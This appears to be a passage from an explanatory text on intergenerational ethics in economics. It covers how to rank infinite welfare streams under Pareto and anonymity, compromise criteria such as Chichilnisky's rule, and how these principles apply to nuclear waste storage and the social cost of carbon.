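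Most economists keep the Pareto principle and apply anonymity only to finite rearrangements of generations. Fatalini and Serafin (2026) explain in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* that anonymity can also cover some infinite rearrangements. A set of rearrangements is compatible with Pareto if repeating any of them, or any combination of them, brings each generation back to its original place after finitely many steps. Swapping generation 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on forever meets this condition. An impartial person may therefore treat (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) as equally good.

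Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, prefer a different axiom. If we rearrange *both* streams in the same way, they argue, the better one should remain better. This permutation invariance is compatible with Pareto, but no ranking that satisfies both can compare every pair of streams. Three streams are enough to show why:

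x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
y = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
z = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

Swapping generation 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on turns x into y and y into x. If x were better than y, then y would also have to be better than x, so neither can be better. If they were equally good, y would have to be better than z, because x is better than z by Pareto. But swapping 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on turns y into z and z into y, so z would also have to be better than y, which is impossible. Therefore x and y cannot be compared.

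Such gaps in a ranking can lead people into bad choices. Someone might exchange x for y, and then y for z, without ever accepting anything worse than what she just gave up, and still end up with z, which is worse than x.

### Rankings that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings exist if anonymity covers only finite rearrangements. Zame (2007) outlines the proof in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* We first call x better than y whenever some finite rearrangement of x is better than y by the Pareto principle. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a general theorem guarantees that we can extend the incomplete ranking to a complete one.

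That theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians pick one member from each of infinitely many sets even without a rule for picking. The proof therefore shows that a complete ranking exists, but not how it ranks the remaining pairs.

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that such a ranking cannot be continuous. A ranking is continuous if it meets the following condition for any streams x and y. If every stream in a series is at least as good as y, and the series approaches x, with the largest gap for any generation shrinking to zero, then x is also at least as good as y. Without continuity, arbitrarily small changes in welfare can reverse a ranking.

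Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no function W can assign a real number to every infinite utility stream so that W(x) > W(y) whenever stream x is better than stream y and W(x) = W(y) whenever they are equally good.

No numerical score for infinite streams can satisfy both Pareto and anonymity. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in some order. For each number r between 0 and 1, there is a stream in which generation t lives at 1 if the t-th fraction is less than r, and at 0 otherwise. Raising one of the stream's zeros to 1 gives an improved copy, which by Pareto would have a higher score, so there would be a gap between the two scores. For any larger r, the original stream has infinitely many additional ones, so by Pareto and anonymity it beats even the improved copy for the smaller r. The gaps for different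 values of r would therefore never overlap. Each gap would contain a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as numbers between 0 and 1, but Georg Cantor proved that there are fewer.

Zame and Luc Lauwers independently showed that nobody can prove such a complete ranking exists without some form of the axiom of choice stronger than economists normally need. Zame concludes that the ranking cannot be "explicitly described".

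Zame also claimed that any such ranking must treat almost all pairs of streams as ties. In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025), Greinecker and Nielsen identify a mistake in his proof and show that a ranking can satisfy both axioms and still rank one stream above the other in almost every pair. Zame's other theorems stand, so nobody can use such a ranking to compare streams, even though it may have few ties.

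Economists disagree about whether to study such rankings at all. Fatalini and Serafin think the two axioms are attractive enough to justify doing so, and they measure how much of the axiom of choice the rankings need. They compare the rankings with voting systems for infinitely many voters that are fair by the standards of Arrow's theorem. If a fair voting system of this kind exists, so does a ranking of streams that satisfies both axioms. Fatalini and Serafin prove that the reverse does not hold, so the rankings require weaker assumptions than the voting systems. This makes the rankings somewhat easier to accept as mathematics, but no more useful to a government.

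### Comparing running totals

A more practical approach is to accept an incomplete ranking. Under the overtaking criterion, x is better than y if there is some generation T after which the running total of x always stays ahead:

x(1) + … + x(t) > y(1) + … + y(t) for every t > T

The table gives the running totals for the three endless policies.

| Total up to generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
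| Hold | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Save | 7 | 19 | 31 | 43 | 115 |
| Spend | 14 | 22 | 30 | 38 | 86 |

Save is ahead of both other policies from the third generation on, and Hold is ahead of Spend from the fourth, so the criterion ranks Save first and Spend last. The criterion is as demanding as the utilitarianism it extends, since even a tiny fixed gain to each later generation would eventually outweigh the first generation's sacrifice.

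In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) proposes giving endless streams totals by using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If the stream (1, 1, 1, …) has a total of ω (omega), then Hold is worth 10ω, Save 12ω − 5 and Spend 8ω + 6. This does not contradict Basu and Mitra, who ruled out only real numbers. Unlike a ranking, these totals show how much better one stream is than another.

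However, the hyperreals do not settle more comparisons without arbitrary choices. Constructing them requires infinitely many such choices, which nobody can fully specify. Ord shows that if we accept only the verdicts that hold whatever those choices are, we get exactly the ranking that the overtaking criterion gives. If we instead rely on one particular set of choices, the ranking is complete but partly arbitrary.

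The overtaking criterion also depends on the order in which people are born. Suppose a policy makes two out of every three generations 1 unit better off and the third 1 unit worse off. The running total of welfare soon becomes permanently higher with the policy than without it. But there are infinitely many winners and infinitely many losers, so the same generations could have come in a different order, with two losers for every winner. The running total would then become permanently lower with the policy. This is awkward for anyone who agrees with Sidgwick that it does not matter when people live.

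Goodman and Lederman avoid the problem by ranking two streams only when the sum of gains and losses comes out the same way no matter what order they are added in. If welfare takes only finitely many levels in each stream, their rule is simple. When a change affects finitely many generations, we add up the gains and losses. When infinitely many generations gain and only finitely many lose, the change is an improvement. When infinitely many gain and infinitely many lose, the rule does not rank the two streams.

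They prove that no other ranking that satisfies Pareto, permutation invariance and a further condition on mixing streams can compare more pairs. But the ranking's lack of an answer is hard to accept in some cases. For example, if a policy gave every even-numbered generation 100 units and took 1 unit from every odd-numbered one, most people would call it an improvement.

### Where adding up and leximin part

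Pareto and anonymity do not require adding up welfare, and leximin satisfies both. We can extend it to endless streams in the same way, by applying leximin to the first t generations and checking whether one stream stays ahead as t grows. This ranks Hold first, then Spend, then Save, because their lowest levels are 10, 8 and 7.

Utilitarians, unlike followers of leximin, accept a further axiom that equal gains and losses cancel out. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post, lists a version of this axiom among those that lead to the overtaking criterion. This version requires that adding the same amounts to both streams does not change how they compare, at least when only finitely many generations differ.

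Anonymity makes (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …) equally good. If we add (9, 10, 10, …) to both, we get (10, 10, 10, …) and (9, 11, 10, …), which must also be equally good. So moving a unit from the first generation to the second makes no difference, and the same reasoning works for any amount.

Followers of leximin instead accept Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) define it in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*. Suppose two streams differ only for generations i and j. If

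y(j) > x(j) > x(i) > y(i)

then x is at least as good as y. In words, any gain to the worse-off generation outweighs any loss to the better-off one, provided the better-off generation stays ahead. For example, it is at least as good for two generations to live at 6 and 10 as at 5 and 20. A utilitarian would object that this gives up 10 units to gain 1.

The priority view falls in between. It accepts the weaker Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours a transfer from a better-off generation to a worse-off one when the gain equals the loss and the better-off one stays ahead. For two generations, welfare levels of 6 and 19 are therefore better than 5 and 20. But it rejects some exchanges that Hammond equity accepts, because a large enough loss to the better off can outweigh a small gain to the worse off.

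Dubey and Laguzzi also show that we can write down a complete ranking that satisfies both Pareto and Hammond equity if every set of welfare levels has a lowest member, as when welfare comes in whole units from zero upwards. Their rule first checks which generations live at the lowest level, then which live at or below the next, and so on. At each level it goes through the generations in order of birth, so it favours earlier generations and violates anonymity. If welfare can take levels that descend for ever, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, we cannot write down any complete ranking that satisfies both principles.

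### Asking for less than Pareto

Another option is to keep anonymity and weaken the Pareto principle. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, studies rankings by long-run average welfare. The average is 10 for Hold, 12 for Save and 8 for Spend. For some streams the average never settles, but Nakamura shows how to extend the ranking to them. The extended ranking is complete, continuous and anonymous, and can be represented by a numerical score.

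Ranking streams of welfare by their long-run average guarantees that one stream is better than another only if every generation gains at least some fixed amount. But a disaster that ruined the lives of the next million generations and then ended would not change the average. This is a very serious drawback, since everyone now alive belongs to those generations.

In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) use a slightly stronger version of Pareto, in which a stream is better if nobody loses and all but finitely many generations gain. They prove that an anonymous score can satisfy this condition if and only if the possible welfare levels do not include a set ordered like the positive and negative whole numbers, which continue without end in both directions. Whole units from zero upwards therefore allow such a score, but a scale that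 includes every number between 0 and 1 does not.

The score for welfare measured in whole units counts how many generations live at the lowest level, then at the next, and ranks streams with fewer as better. Once a level contains infinitely many generations, higher levels don't affect the ranking. So (2, 1, 1, …) ties with (1, 1, 1, …), even though its first generation is better off.

### Two compromises

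Graciela Chichilnisky replaced anonymity with a less strict idea of fairness. In *Sustainable Development* (2013), she requires that neither the present nor the future be a dictator. The present is a dictator if, once one welfare stream ranks above another, no change to the welfare of sufficiently distant generations can reverse the ranking. The future is a dictator if no change to the welfare of early generations can reverse it.

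Discounting creates a "dictatorship of the present" if welfare has upper and lower limits. Once one stream ranks above another, no change to the welfare of sufficiently distant generations can reverse the ranking. Suppose each generation counts half as much as the one before, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Spend then scores 11 and Hold scores 10. Spend would still rank higher if everyone after the tenth generation lived at 0 under Spend and at 20 under Hold, because those later generations have a combined weight of less than a thousandth. Ranking streams by their long-run level has the opposite fault, because it ignores any finite number of early generations.

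Chichilnisky's rule takes a weighted average of the two:

(1 − θ) × discounted sum + θ × long-run level

Here θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, replace the long-run level with the welfare of the worst-off generation:

(1 − θ) × discounted sum + θ × lowest level

This table sets θ at one half and uses the same halving weights.

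| Policy | Discounted sum | Long-run level | Lowest level | Chichilnisky's rule | Mixed Bentham–Rawls rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | 10.0 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Save | 9.5 | 12 | 7 | 10.75 | 8.25 |
| Spend | 11.0 | 8 | 8 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Discounting alone puts Spend first, Chichilnisky's rule puts Save first, and the mixed rule puts Hold first.

Chichilnisky's rule can rank any two streams, but in many models of economic growth it has no best plan. As Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long explain, the long-run level does not depend on when the economy reaches it. A society can therefore always raise the discounted sum, without lowering the long-run level, by postponing its extra saving by another generation, but if it postpones forever, it never reaches that level.

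The mixed rule avoids this in the models examined. In one, people live off a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and value the stock itself as well as what they harvest. The stock starts at half the size it would eventually reach under discounted utilitarianism. Under that theory, the first generation consumes 43% of the eventual level. Under maximin, every generation stays just below 60%. Under the mixed rule, the first generation consumes about 50%, and welfare remains constant for about 18 generations while the stock recovers, then rises.

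This is a sensible compromise for a poor society. But both rules contain a discounted sum, so they still treat people differently because of when they live. Under Chichilnisky's rule, the score of Save rises from 10.75 to 11.38 if the second generation makes the sacrifice instead of the first, a change Sidgwick would not have considered an improvement.

### If the future is finite

The simplest response is that these problems do not matter because humanity will not last for ever. Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, quote an estimate by Asheim that the Earth will remain habitable for another 500 million years. With 10 billion people alive at a time and lives of 73 years, that allows roughly seven million future people for each person now alive. The total number of people is still finite, so totals and minimums exist, and both sum-ranking and leximin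 satisfy Pareto and full anonymity.

Extinction discounting works even if we do not know when humanity will go extinct, as long as the *expected* number of people is finite and individual welfare is bounded.

Ord replies that infinity is harder to avoid than this suggests. It arises if we give any probability at all to an endless future, and it can arise even if we are certain that humanity will die out, because we don't know how high the risk of extinction is. Suppose the risk per century is constant, with a 1/2 chance that it is 1/2, a 1/4 chance that it is 1/4, a 1/8 chance that it is 1/8, and so on. Humanity can expect to last 2 centuries if the risk is 1/2, 4 if it is 1/4, and 8 if it is 1/8. Weighted by its probability, each possibility adds one century to the overall expectation, so the total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite.

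We could exclude this by setting a minimum risk, perhaps based on the ageing of the sun. The expected total would then be finite, but it might depend heavily on a minimum that nobody can estimate well. A finite future can also be almost as demanding as an endless one, as in the earlier case with 1,000 later generations.

Khan and Stinchcombe accept that the future is finite but find infinite models useful if they are treated as limits of larger and larger finite ones. They therefore require a ranking to be indifferent to swapping the welfare of the early and late halves of history in each finite model. Rules that neglect the distant future fail this test. In their model, though, any fixed number of generations is a vanishing share of the whole, so a benefit to the living alone counts for nothing, whereas it would still count for a little in a real population of seven million generations.

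Planners may not need a complete ranking. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) describes the "agreeable plans" that Hammond and James Mirrlees proposed in 1973. A plan is agreeable if following it now sacrifices almost no welfare compared with the best plan for the true length of the future, as long as people learn that length far enough in advance. Where such a plan exists, a government can decide how much to save this year without knowing whether history will last ten thousand years or a hundred million. Not every economy has an agreeable plan, and none of these methods deals satisfactorily with Gale's endlessly shared cake.

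## Four principles applied to nuclear waste and climate change

Governments have to decide where to put nuclear waste and how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions without waiting for a complete ranking of infinitely long futures. The activities that produce the waste and the emissions mostly benefit people now alive, while most of the harm comes later. The principles' verdicts depend on facts that the simple examples fixed in advance, such as how likely a leak is and how rich its victims will be.

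### A store that leaks in 500 years

Spent reactor fuel contains fission products such as caesium-137, which give off intense radiation but lose nearly all their toxicity within about 600 years. It also contains heavier elements such as plutonium, which radiate less intensely but decay much more slowly. The heavier elements take about 10,000 years to become no more toxic than the uranium ore the fuel came from, by the rough measure in Cochran and Bodde (1983), *Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management*.

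In *The Social Rate of Discount for Nuclear Waste Storage*, Schulze, Brookshire and Sandler (1981) compared benefit–cost analysis with formal models of three ethical positions: utilitarian, libertarian and democratic. They thought benefit–cost analysis had failed on this question because it has to put a price on risks to life and a present value on events thousands of years away. In *Ethics and environmental economics*, Kneese and Schulze (1985) used a related scheme with an egalitarian criterion, based on the welfare of the worst-off people, and an elitist one, based on the welfare of the best-off.

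Such criteria can conflict. For example, suppose people alive today can save £5 million by choosing a nuclear waste store that will leak in 500 years and cause £1 billion of damage.

| Criterion | When the cheaper store is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Benefit–cost analysis | The market discount rate is above 1.07% |
| Utilitarian, with η at 1 | The victims are more than 200 times as rich as we are |
| Libertarian | A fund will actually compensate the victims |
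| Democratic | Later people can still monitor the store and empty it |
| Egalitarian | The victims are better off than we are, even after the leak |
| Elitist | We are better off than the victims would be without the leak |

At a discount rate of 3%, the £1 billion of damage counts as £381 today, so a benefit–cost analyst would choose the cheaper store. At 1%, it counts as £6.9 million, and the analyst would choose the better store. A utilitarian who refuses pure time discounting must estimate how much welfare the victims will lose. If they are no richer than we are, their loss is 200 times our gain. For them to be 200 times as rich, consumption per person would have to grow by 1.07% a year for five centuries.

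Libertarians who permit compensated harm can use the same arithmetic as benefit–cost analysts, but they set a much stronger condition over 500 years. At a return of 1.07%, the £5 million saved would grow to £1 billion, and at 3% a fund of £381 would be enough. Benefit–cost analysts approve a project if the winners *could* compensate the losers, whereas these libertarians require the money to exist and to reach the victims.

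Compensation is difficult to arrange even for the living. In *Managing Nuclear Wastes* (1981), Cummings and Utton describe a proposal by the economist Linda Cohen under which state governments would insure the operators of waste sites and the federal government would insure the states. Cohen saw that operators are best placed to warn victims of a leak but have a reason to hide it, since reporting it may force them to close the site and lose their income. Offers of payment can also frighten residents, who often take them as a bribe and a sign of danger, according to COWAM 2, a European project on local decisions about nuclear waste.

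A democratic criterion puts a fair process before efficiency. Later generations cannot vote on today's decision, but we can leave them able to change it. Cummings and Utton explain that the criterion therefore favours nuclear waste stores that people can monitor and reopen.

That seems respectful, but later people have to pay for it. If guarding the store costs £100,000 a year, the bill over 500 years is £50 million. A fund that covered that yearly cost for ever would need £5 million at a return of 2%, which is everything the present generation saved. A store that people can reopen is also more dangerous than a sealed one if a later society loses the skill or the money to look after it. But the Paris School of Economics summarises research in which burying all nuclear waste deep underground is expensive enough to slow economic growth.

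The egalitarian and elitist criteria give opposite answers because the first protects whoever is poorer and the second protects whoever is richer. Few people would defend the elitist criterion, but it shows that expecting later people to be richer weakens the case for protecting them only if we already think that the badly off should come first or that they benefit more from money.

### No more risk than the ore

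Thomas Cochran proposed that nuclear waste should pose no greater risk to all future generations than the original uranium ore would have posed if nobody had mined it. This test requires neither a discount rate nor a forecast of wealth.

He imagines turning the waste back into identical ore and burying it in identical surroundings, so that later people would face exactly the risk they would have faced anyway. Real waste is more toxic than ore at first, so the store has to be most secure for about the first 2,000 years and can gradually become less secure after that.

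Cochran's argument for the test begins with consent. A fair decision would consider how everyone affected feels about the outcome, but we cannot consult people who are not yet born. He therefore rejected the US Environmental Protection Agency's suggestion that risks acceptable to people today are also acceptable to impose on later generations. He borrowed the idea that justice between generations means equal opportunity from Brian Barry and the economist Talbot Page, and concluded that each generation should try "to leave the earth as it was when they arrived".

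This principle is like the rule that hikers should leave a mountain hut as clean as they found it. It suits radioactive waste better than capital, because applying it to waste does not require estimating what a factory will be worth to people in 2200. It also avoids the non-identity problem, because it compares the risks with and without the waste for whoever will be alive. Libertarians can use it to decide which risks are trivial enough to impose without consent, namely those that nature would have imposed.

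The test ignores everything else the living leave behind. Cochran intended this, because he thought it unfair to take benefits now, impose hazards later and treat the two as balanced. But suppose one reactor programme raises the risk slightly above that of the ore and pays for a vaccine that saves millions of later lives, while the alternative adds no risk and saves nobody. Under Cochran's test, the alternative would be better. A rule about the total risk can also be too lenient. It would allow us to move a hazard from an empty desert to the edge of a town if we made the store safe enough to keep the expected number of deaths the same. The people of that town could fairly ask why the risk should now fall on them.

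In his reply to Cochran, David Bodde accepted that waste policy should be neutral between generations but disagreed about how to interpret this. Neutrality could apply to the risk alone or to opportunities as a whole. The broader version could allow the vaccine to make up for the added risk, but it would bring back all the problems of deciding what compensates for what.

### The cost of a ton of carbon dioxide

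Restoring the atmosphere to its earlier state would be too expensive, so most economists look for the best balance between the costs of cutting emissions and the damage the cuts prevent. They often express the result as the social cost of carbon, which is the loss of present consumption that would reduce social welfare as much as emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A government can set a carbon tax at this amount.

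Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Priority for the Worse Off and the Social Cost of Carbon*, calculated this cost with Nordhaus's RICE model, which divides the world into regions. They kept the model's climate and economy the same and changed only the principle, using utilitarianism with pure time discounting for one set of results and the priority view without it for the other. Their central values were 1 for η, 1% for the discount rate δ and 1 for γ, which measures how much priority the worse off receive.

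The priority view's results also depend on where the zero of the welfare scale is set. Adler and colleagues set it at consumption of $500 a year, close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, so people just above $500 have nearly absolute priority over everyone else.

With η at 1, a person who consumes c dollars a year has a welfare of log(c/500). The value of a later person's dollar, relative to a dollar for someone now alive, is

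(c now / c later) × (welfare now / welfare later)^γ

The first fraction reflects diminishing marginal welfare, which utilitarians accept, and the second reflects the additional priority for the worse off. If later people will be richer than we are, both fractions are less than 1 and damage to them counts for less, while if they will be poorer, both are more than 1 and it counts for more. Raising γ strengthens the effect in both cases.

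The next table applies the formula to someone who consumes $10,000 a year now. It shows how many dollars that person should give up to prevent a loss of one dollar a century from now.

| Later person consumes | No discounting, γ = 0 | Discounting at 1%, γ = 0 | No discounting, γ = 1 | No discounting, γ = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $40,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| $20,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
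| $10,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $5,000 | 2.00 | 0.74 | 2.60 | 3.39 |

Pure time discounting cuts the figure by the same proportion in every row, even when the later person is poorer, whereas the priority view reduces it only when the later person is richer. This gives the priority view an advantage over discounting for anyone who wants to avoid excessive sacrifice, because it stops protecting the living when later people need help more.

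In the RICE model, a utilitarian's social cost of carbon exceeds $10,000 a ton if η is zero and there is no discounting, but a γ slightly above 0.5 is enough to prevent such extreme figures. At the central values, however, the priority view usually gives a higher cost of carbon than discounted utilitarianism does, because it does not discount the welfare of later people and many victims of climate change will be poor. When η is above 0.5, its figure is never more than five times as high.

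Much also depends on who pays. If γ is 1 and the later victim consumes $10,000, someone who now consumes $50,000 should give up $7.69 to prevent each dollar of damage, while someone who consumes $2,500 should give up only 13 cents. Adler and colleagues accordingly found that the priority view's social cost of carbon is between $1,500 and $3,000 a ton if Americans bear the cost, and far lower if Africans do.

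These figures partly answer the economist Thomas Schelling's objection, reported by Howarth (2011) in *Intergenerational Justice*, that cutting emissions takes from relatively poor people now to benefit richer people later. The objection is strong against making Indian farmers pay for the cuts, but weak against making rich Americans pay, since many of the people they would protect will be poorer than they are. The large American figures are based on the assumption that a government cares no more about its own citizens than about anyone else, now or later, so they are not a forecast of any likely tax.

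### Changing the principle in other ways

Followers of maximin can ask whether stabilizing the climate would leave any generation worse off than people are now. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, in *A dynamic analysis of human welfare in a warming planet*, studied this with a model in which quality of life includes education, knowledge and the environment as well as consumption. Starting from the low emissions that stabilization requires, they applied maximin and then Roemer's rule that lets quality of life grow at a chosen rate.

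On the paths that Llavador and colleagues computed, every generation has a higher quality of life than people had in 2000, but society has to double the share of labour it devotes to creating knowledge. This suggests that society can follow maximin without having to choose between protecting the climate and the welfare of people alive today. However, because the model takes low emissions as given, it shows that maximin is compatible with deep cuts, not that maximin requires them.

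Dietz and Asheim (2015) tested climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism. This rule discounts ordinary climate damage in a growing economy because later people are richer, but it would not discount a catastrophe that left them poorer than we are. The best policy under the rule therefore depends heavily on how likely such a catastrophe is.

More recent work focuses on whose welfare and whose preferences to count. Many climate models use Negishi weights, which give the welfare of the rich more weight to offset the greater good that money does for the poor. A dollar of damage then counts the same in Chad as in Switzerland. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) compares this approach with weighting everyone's welfare equally, as utilitarianism requires.

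Equal weights make damage in poor regions count for more, which is a reason for a higher carbon price. But they also make the costs of cutting emissions there count for more. A uniform world price produces the largest additional cuts where the cost of cutting rises most slowly. If that is in poor countries and nobody compensates them, equal weights could justify a lower price. A utilitarian therefore has to know which countries will bear the costs before deciding whether Negishi weights make climate policy too weak.

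*The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) keeps discounting but calculates a separate social cost of carbon from the preferences of each of about 80,000 survey respondents. The weighted average of these costs is $30.50 per ton of carbon, or about $8.30 per ton of carbon dioxide. Averaging the preferences first and then calculating a single cost gives only $5.40 per ton of carbon. The first method gives a higher figure because the cost based on an impatient person's preferences cannot fall below zero, while the cost based on a patient person's can be very high.

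The result is a reason not to base policy on the preferences of an imaginary average person. It does not explain why the patience of living people should determine how much later people matter. Roemer objects to using one generation's attitudes in this way, because fairness requires equal concern for all generations.

None of these studies settles what to do if climate policy changes how many people will live. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), which reviews four decades of estimates, finds no compelling welfare function for a population whose growth depends on the policy. Given the proofs about ranking populations, economists are unlikely to find one that satisfies everybody.

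### Cutting emissions without a sacrifice

In *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992), Broome asked how much the present generation should sacrifice to limit climate change. He later argued that it need not sacrifice anything.

People burn too much fossil fuel because they do not pay for the harm it does to others. If preventing the harm costs less than the harm itself, cutting emissions produces a gain that present and future generations can share. People today pass on a damaged climate, but they also pass on a great deal of ordinary capital, such as roads and factories. Broome proposes that they cut emissions and make up their loss by investing less in ordinary capital. Later generations would inherit fewer factories but a better climate, and could be better off on balance.

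Suppose that cutting emissions lowers the welfare of people alive today by 1 unit and spares later people a loss of 6 units, while ordinary investment gives later people 3 units for every unit that people alive today give up.

| Policy | The living | Later people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go on emitting | 10 | 20 |
| Cut emissions and bear the cost | 9 | 26 |
| Cut emissions and invest less | 10 | 23 |

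Sum-ranking puts the sacrifice first, with a total of 35 against 33 for Broome's proposal. Leximin and the priority view with −1/w put Broome's proposal first. All three rank his proposal above continuing to emit, because it makes later people better off and nobody worse off. A strict egalitarian who looks only at the gap between generations would prefer to continue emitting, but an egalitarian who also values total welfare and gives the gap a weight k of less than 1 would not. Broome thinks the sacrifice would be better than his proposal, but he points out that governments have failed for decades to persuade voters to make it.

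Libertarians can accept the proposal for a reason besides compensation. They recognize no duty to save for future generations, so investing less only withholds a gift, while cutting emissions stops a harm. They need not decide whether money could ever make up for a flooded home, at least for the harm that the cuts prevent. Any remaining emissions would still require compensation.

Two difficulties remain. The exchange may benefit later people as a whole but still leave some of them worse off, since those who inherit fewer factories may live in Germany while those who escape the flood live in Bangladesh. And a government would probably borrow to carry out the plan, leaving later taxpayers to repay the debt through taxes that Brätland would call theft. A critic could add that the victims are in effect paying the polluters to stop.

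The proposal also works only if preventing climate damage yields a higher return than other investment. If the cuts spared later people only 2 units instead of 6, investing less would leave them at 19, below the 20 they would have had anyway. In *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation*, Goulder and Williams (2012) separate two questions that economists often answer with one discount rate. The return on capital helps to show whether the winners could compensate the losers. Judging whether the policy raises social welfare requires a rate that reflects an ethical view.

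At the 6% return that Howarth cites for world stock markets, a dollar spent on the climate has to prevent $339 of damage a century from now, or $39 million three centuries from now, to do as well as a dollar invested. Investors probably could not earn 6% for that long, particularly in a badly damaged climate. Howarth and Norgaard (1992), in *Intergenerational Transfers and the Social Discount Rate*, add that the market rate is right only if the distribution of wealth between generations is itself acceptable.

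Laurence Kotlikoff and his colleagues calculated a plan of this kind in *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (2019). Under Nordhaus's damage estimates, a carbon tax that starts at $30 a ton and rises 1.5% a year can make every generation better off by the equivalent of 0.73% of its consumption, if later generations pay transfers to earlier ones. Without the transfers, some people now alive lose up to 0.84%. If climate damage is six times as large, the tax starts at $70 and everyone gains almost 5%.

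### Disagreements that are not about ethics

The last comparison changes only the damage and keeps the same principle. In *The Ethics of Distribution in a Warming Planet*, Roemer (2009) insists on keeping the two separate. A welfare function should express our ethical views about trade-offs between generations, and a separate description of nature and technology should specify which streams are possible. He complains that many people in the climate debate want the welfare function to do both.

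Two utilitarians can share every ethical view and still disagree about climate change because they expect different rates of economic growth. Suppose both set δ at zero and η at 2, but one expects consumption to grow by 2% a year and the other by 0.5%. The first would value a loss of 1,000,000 in a century at 19,000 today, and the second at 369,000. This gap is about as large as the one between someone who rejects pure time discounting and someone who applies it at 3% a year.

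Maximin is even more sensitive to growth. Stern's highest estimate of climate damage, as Howarth reports it, was equivalent to losing 20% of output permanently, while preventing it would cost about 1%. If consumption grows by 2% a year for a century, people who suffer the full loss will still be nearly six times as rich as we are, and maximin gives us no reason to give up anything for them. If it grows by less than about 0.22% a year, the same damage leaves them poorer than us, and maximin requires us to help. It would require us to help at higher growth rates too if we applied it to individuals rather than to typical members of each generation, since a farmer who loses her land may be destitute even in a rich century.

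How much the climate will warm is also uncertain, whichever welfare function is used. The estimates Roemer used give a 90% chance that stabilizing greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million would lead to between 1.5 and 5.2 °C of further warming.

Estimates of the risk from nuclear waste may be wrong in ways nobody has thought of. Cummings and Utton recall that before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, analysts had judged that kind of malfunction very unlikely, but they had based their calculation on a different company's reactor design. For the correct design, the odds were about one in 16 for each year a reactor ran. A utilitarian, a libertarian and Cochran would all have approved a plant based on the first estimate, but might have rejected it based on the second.

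The principles agree most about dangers that could leave later people much worse off than we are. In that case, utilitarians and supporters of the priority view count later people's losses for more than ours. Maximin and the sufficiency view protect later people because they are badly off, and Rawls's principle protects them if just institutions might collapse. Libertarians object to the emissions that endanger them. These are all reasons to pay something now to prevent a climate catastrophe or to keep waste out of the water supply, even if such harm is unlikely. The reasons differ in strength, and a strict libertarian would still ask who is paying.

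For milder damage in a much richer world, the ethical differences are larger, and better forecasts would help show how much they matter. But forecasts over such long periods may not improve much. Broome repeats Schelling's exercise of imagining someone in 1900 trying to predict how the climate would affect people at the end of the century. Life expectancy in the United States was 47 at the time, and nobody had imagined electronics.
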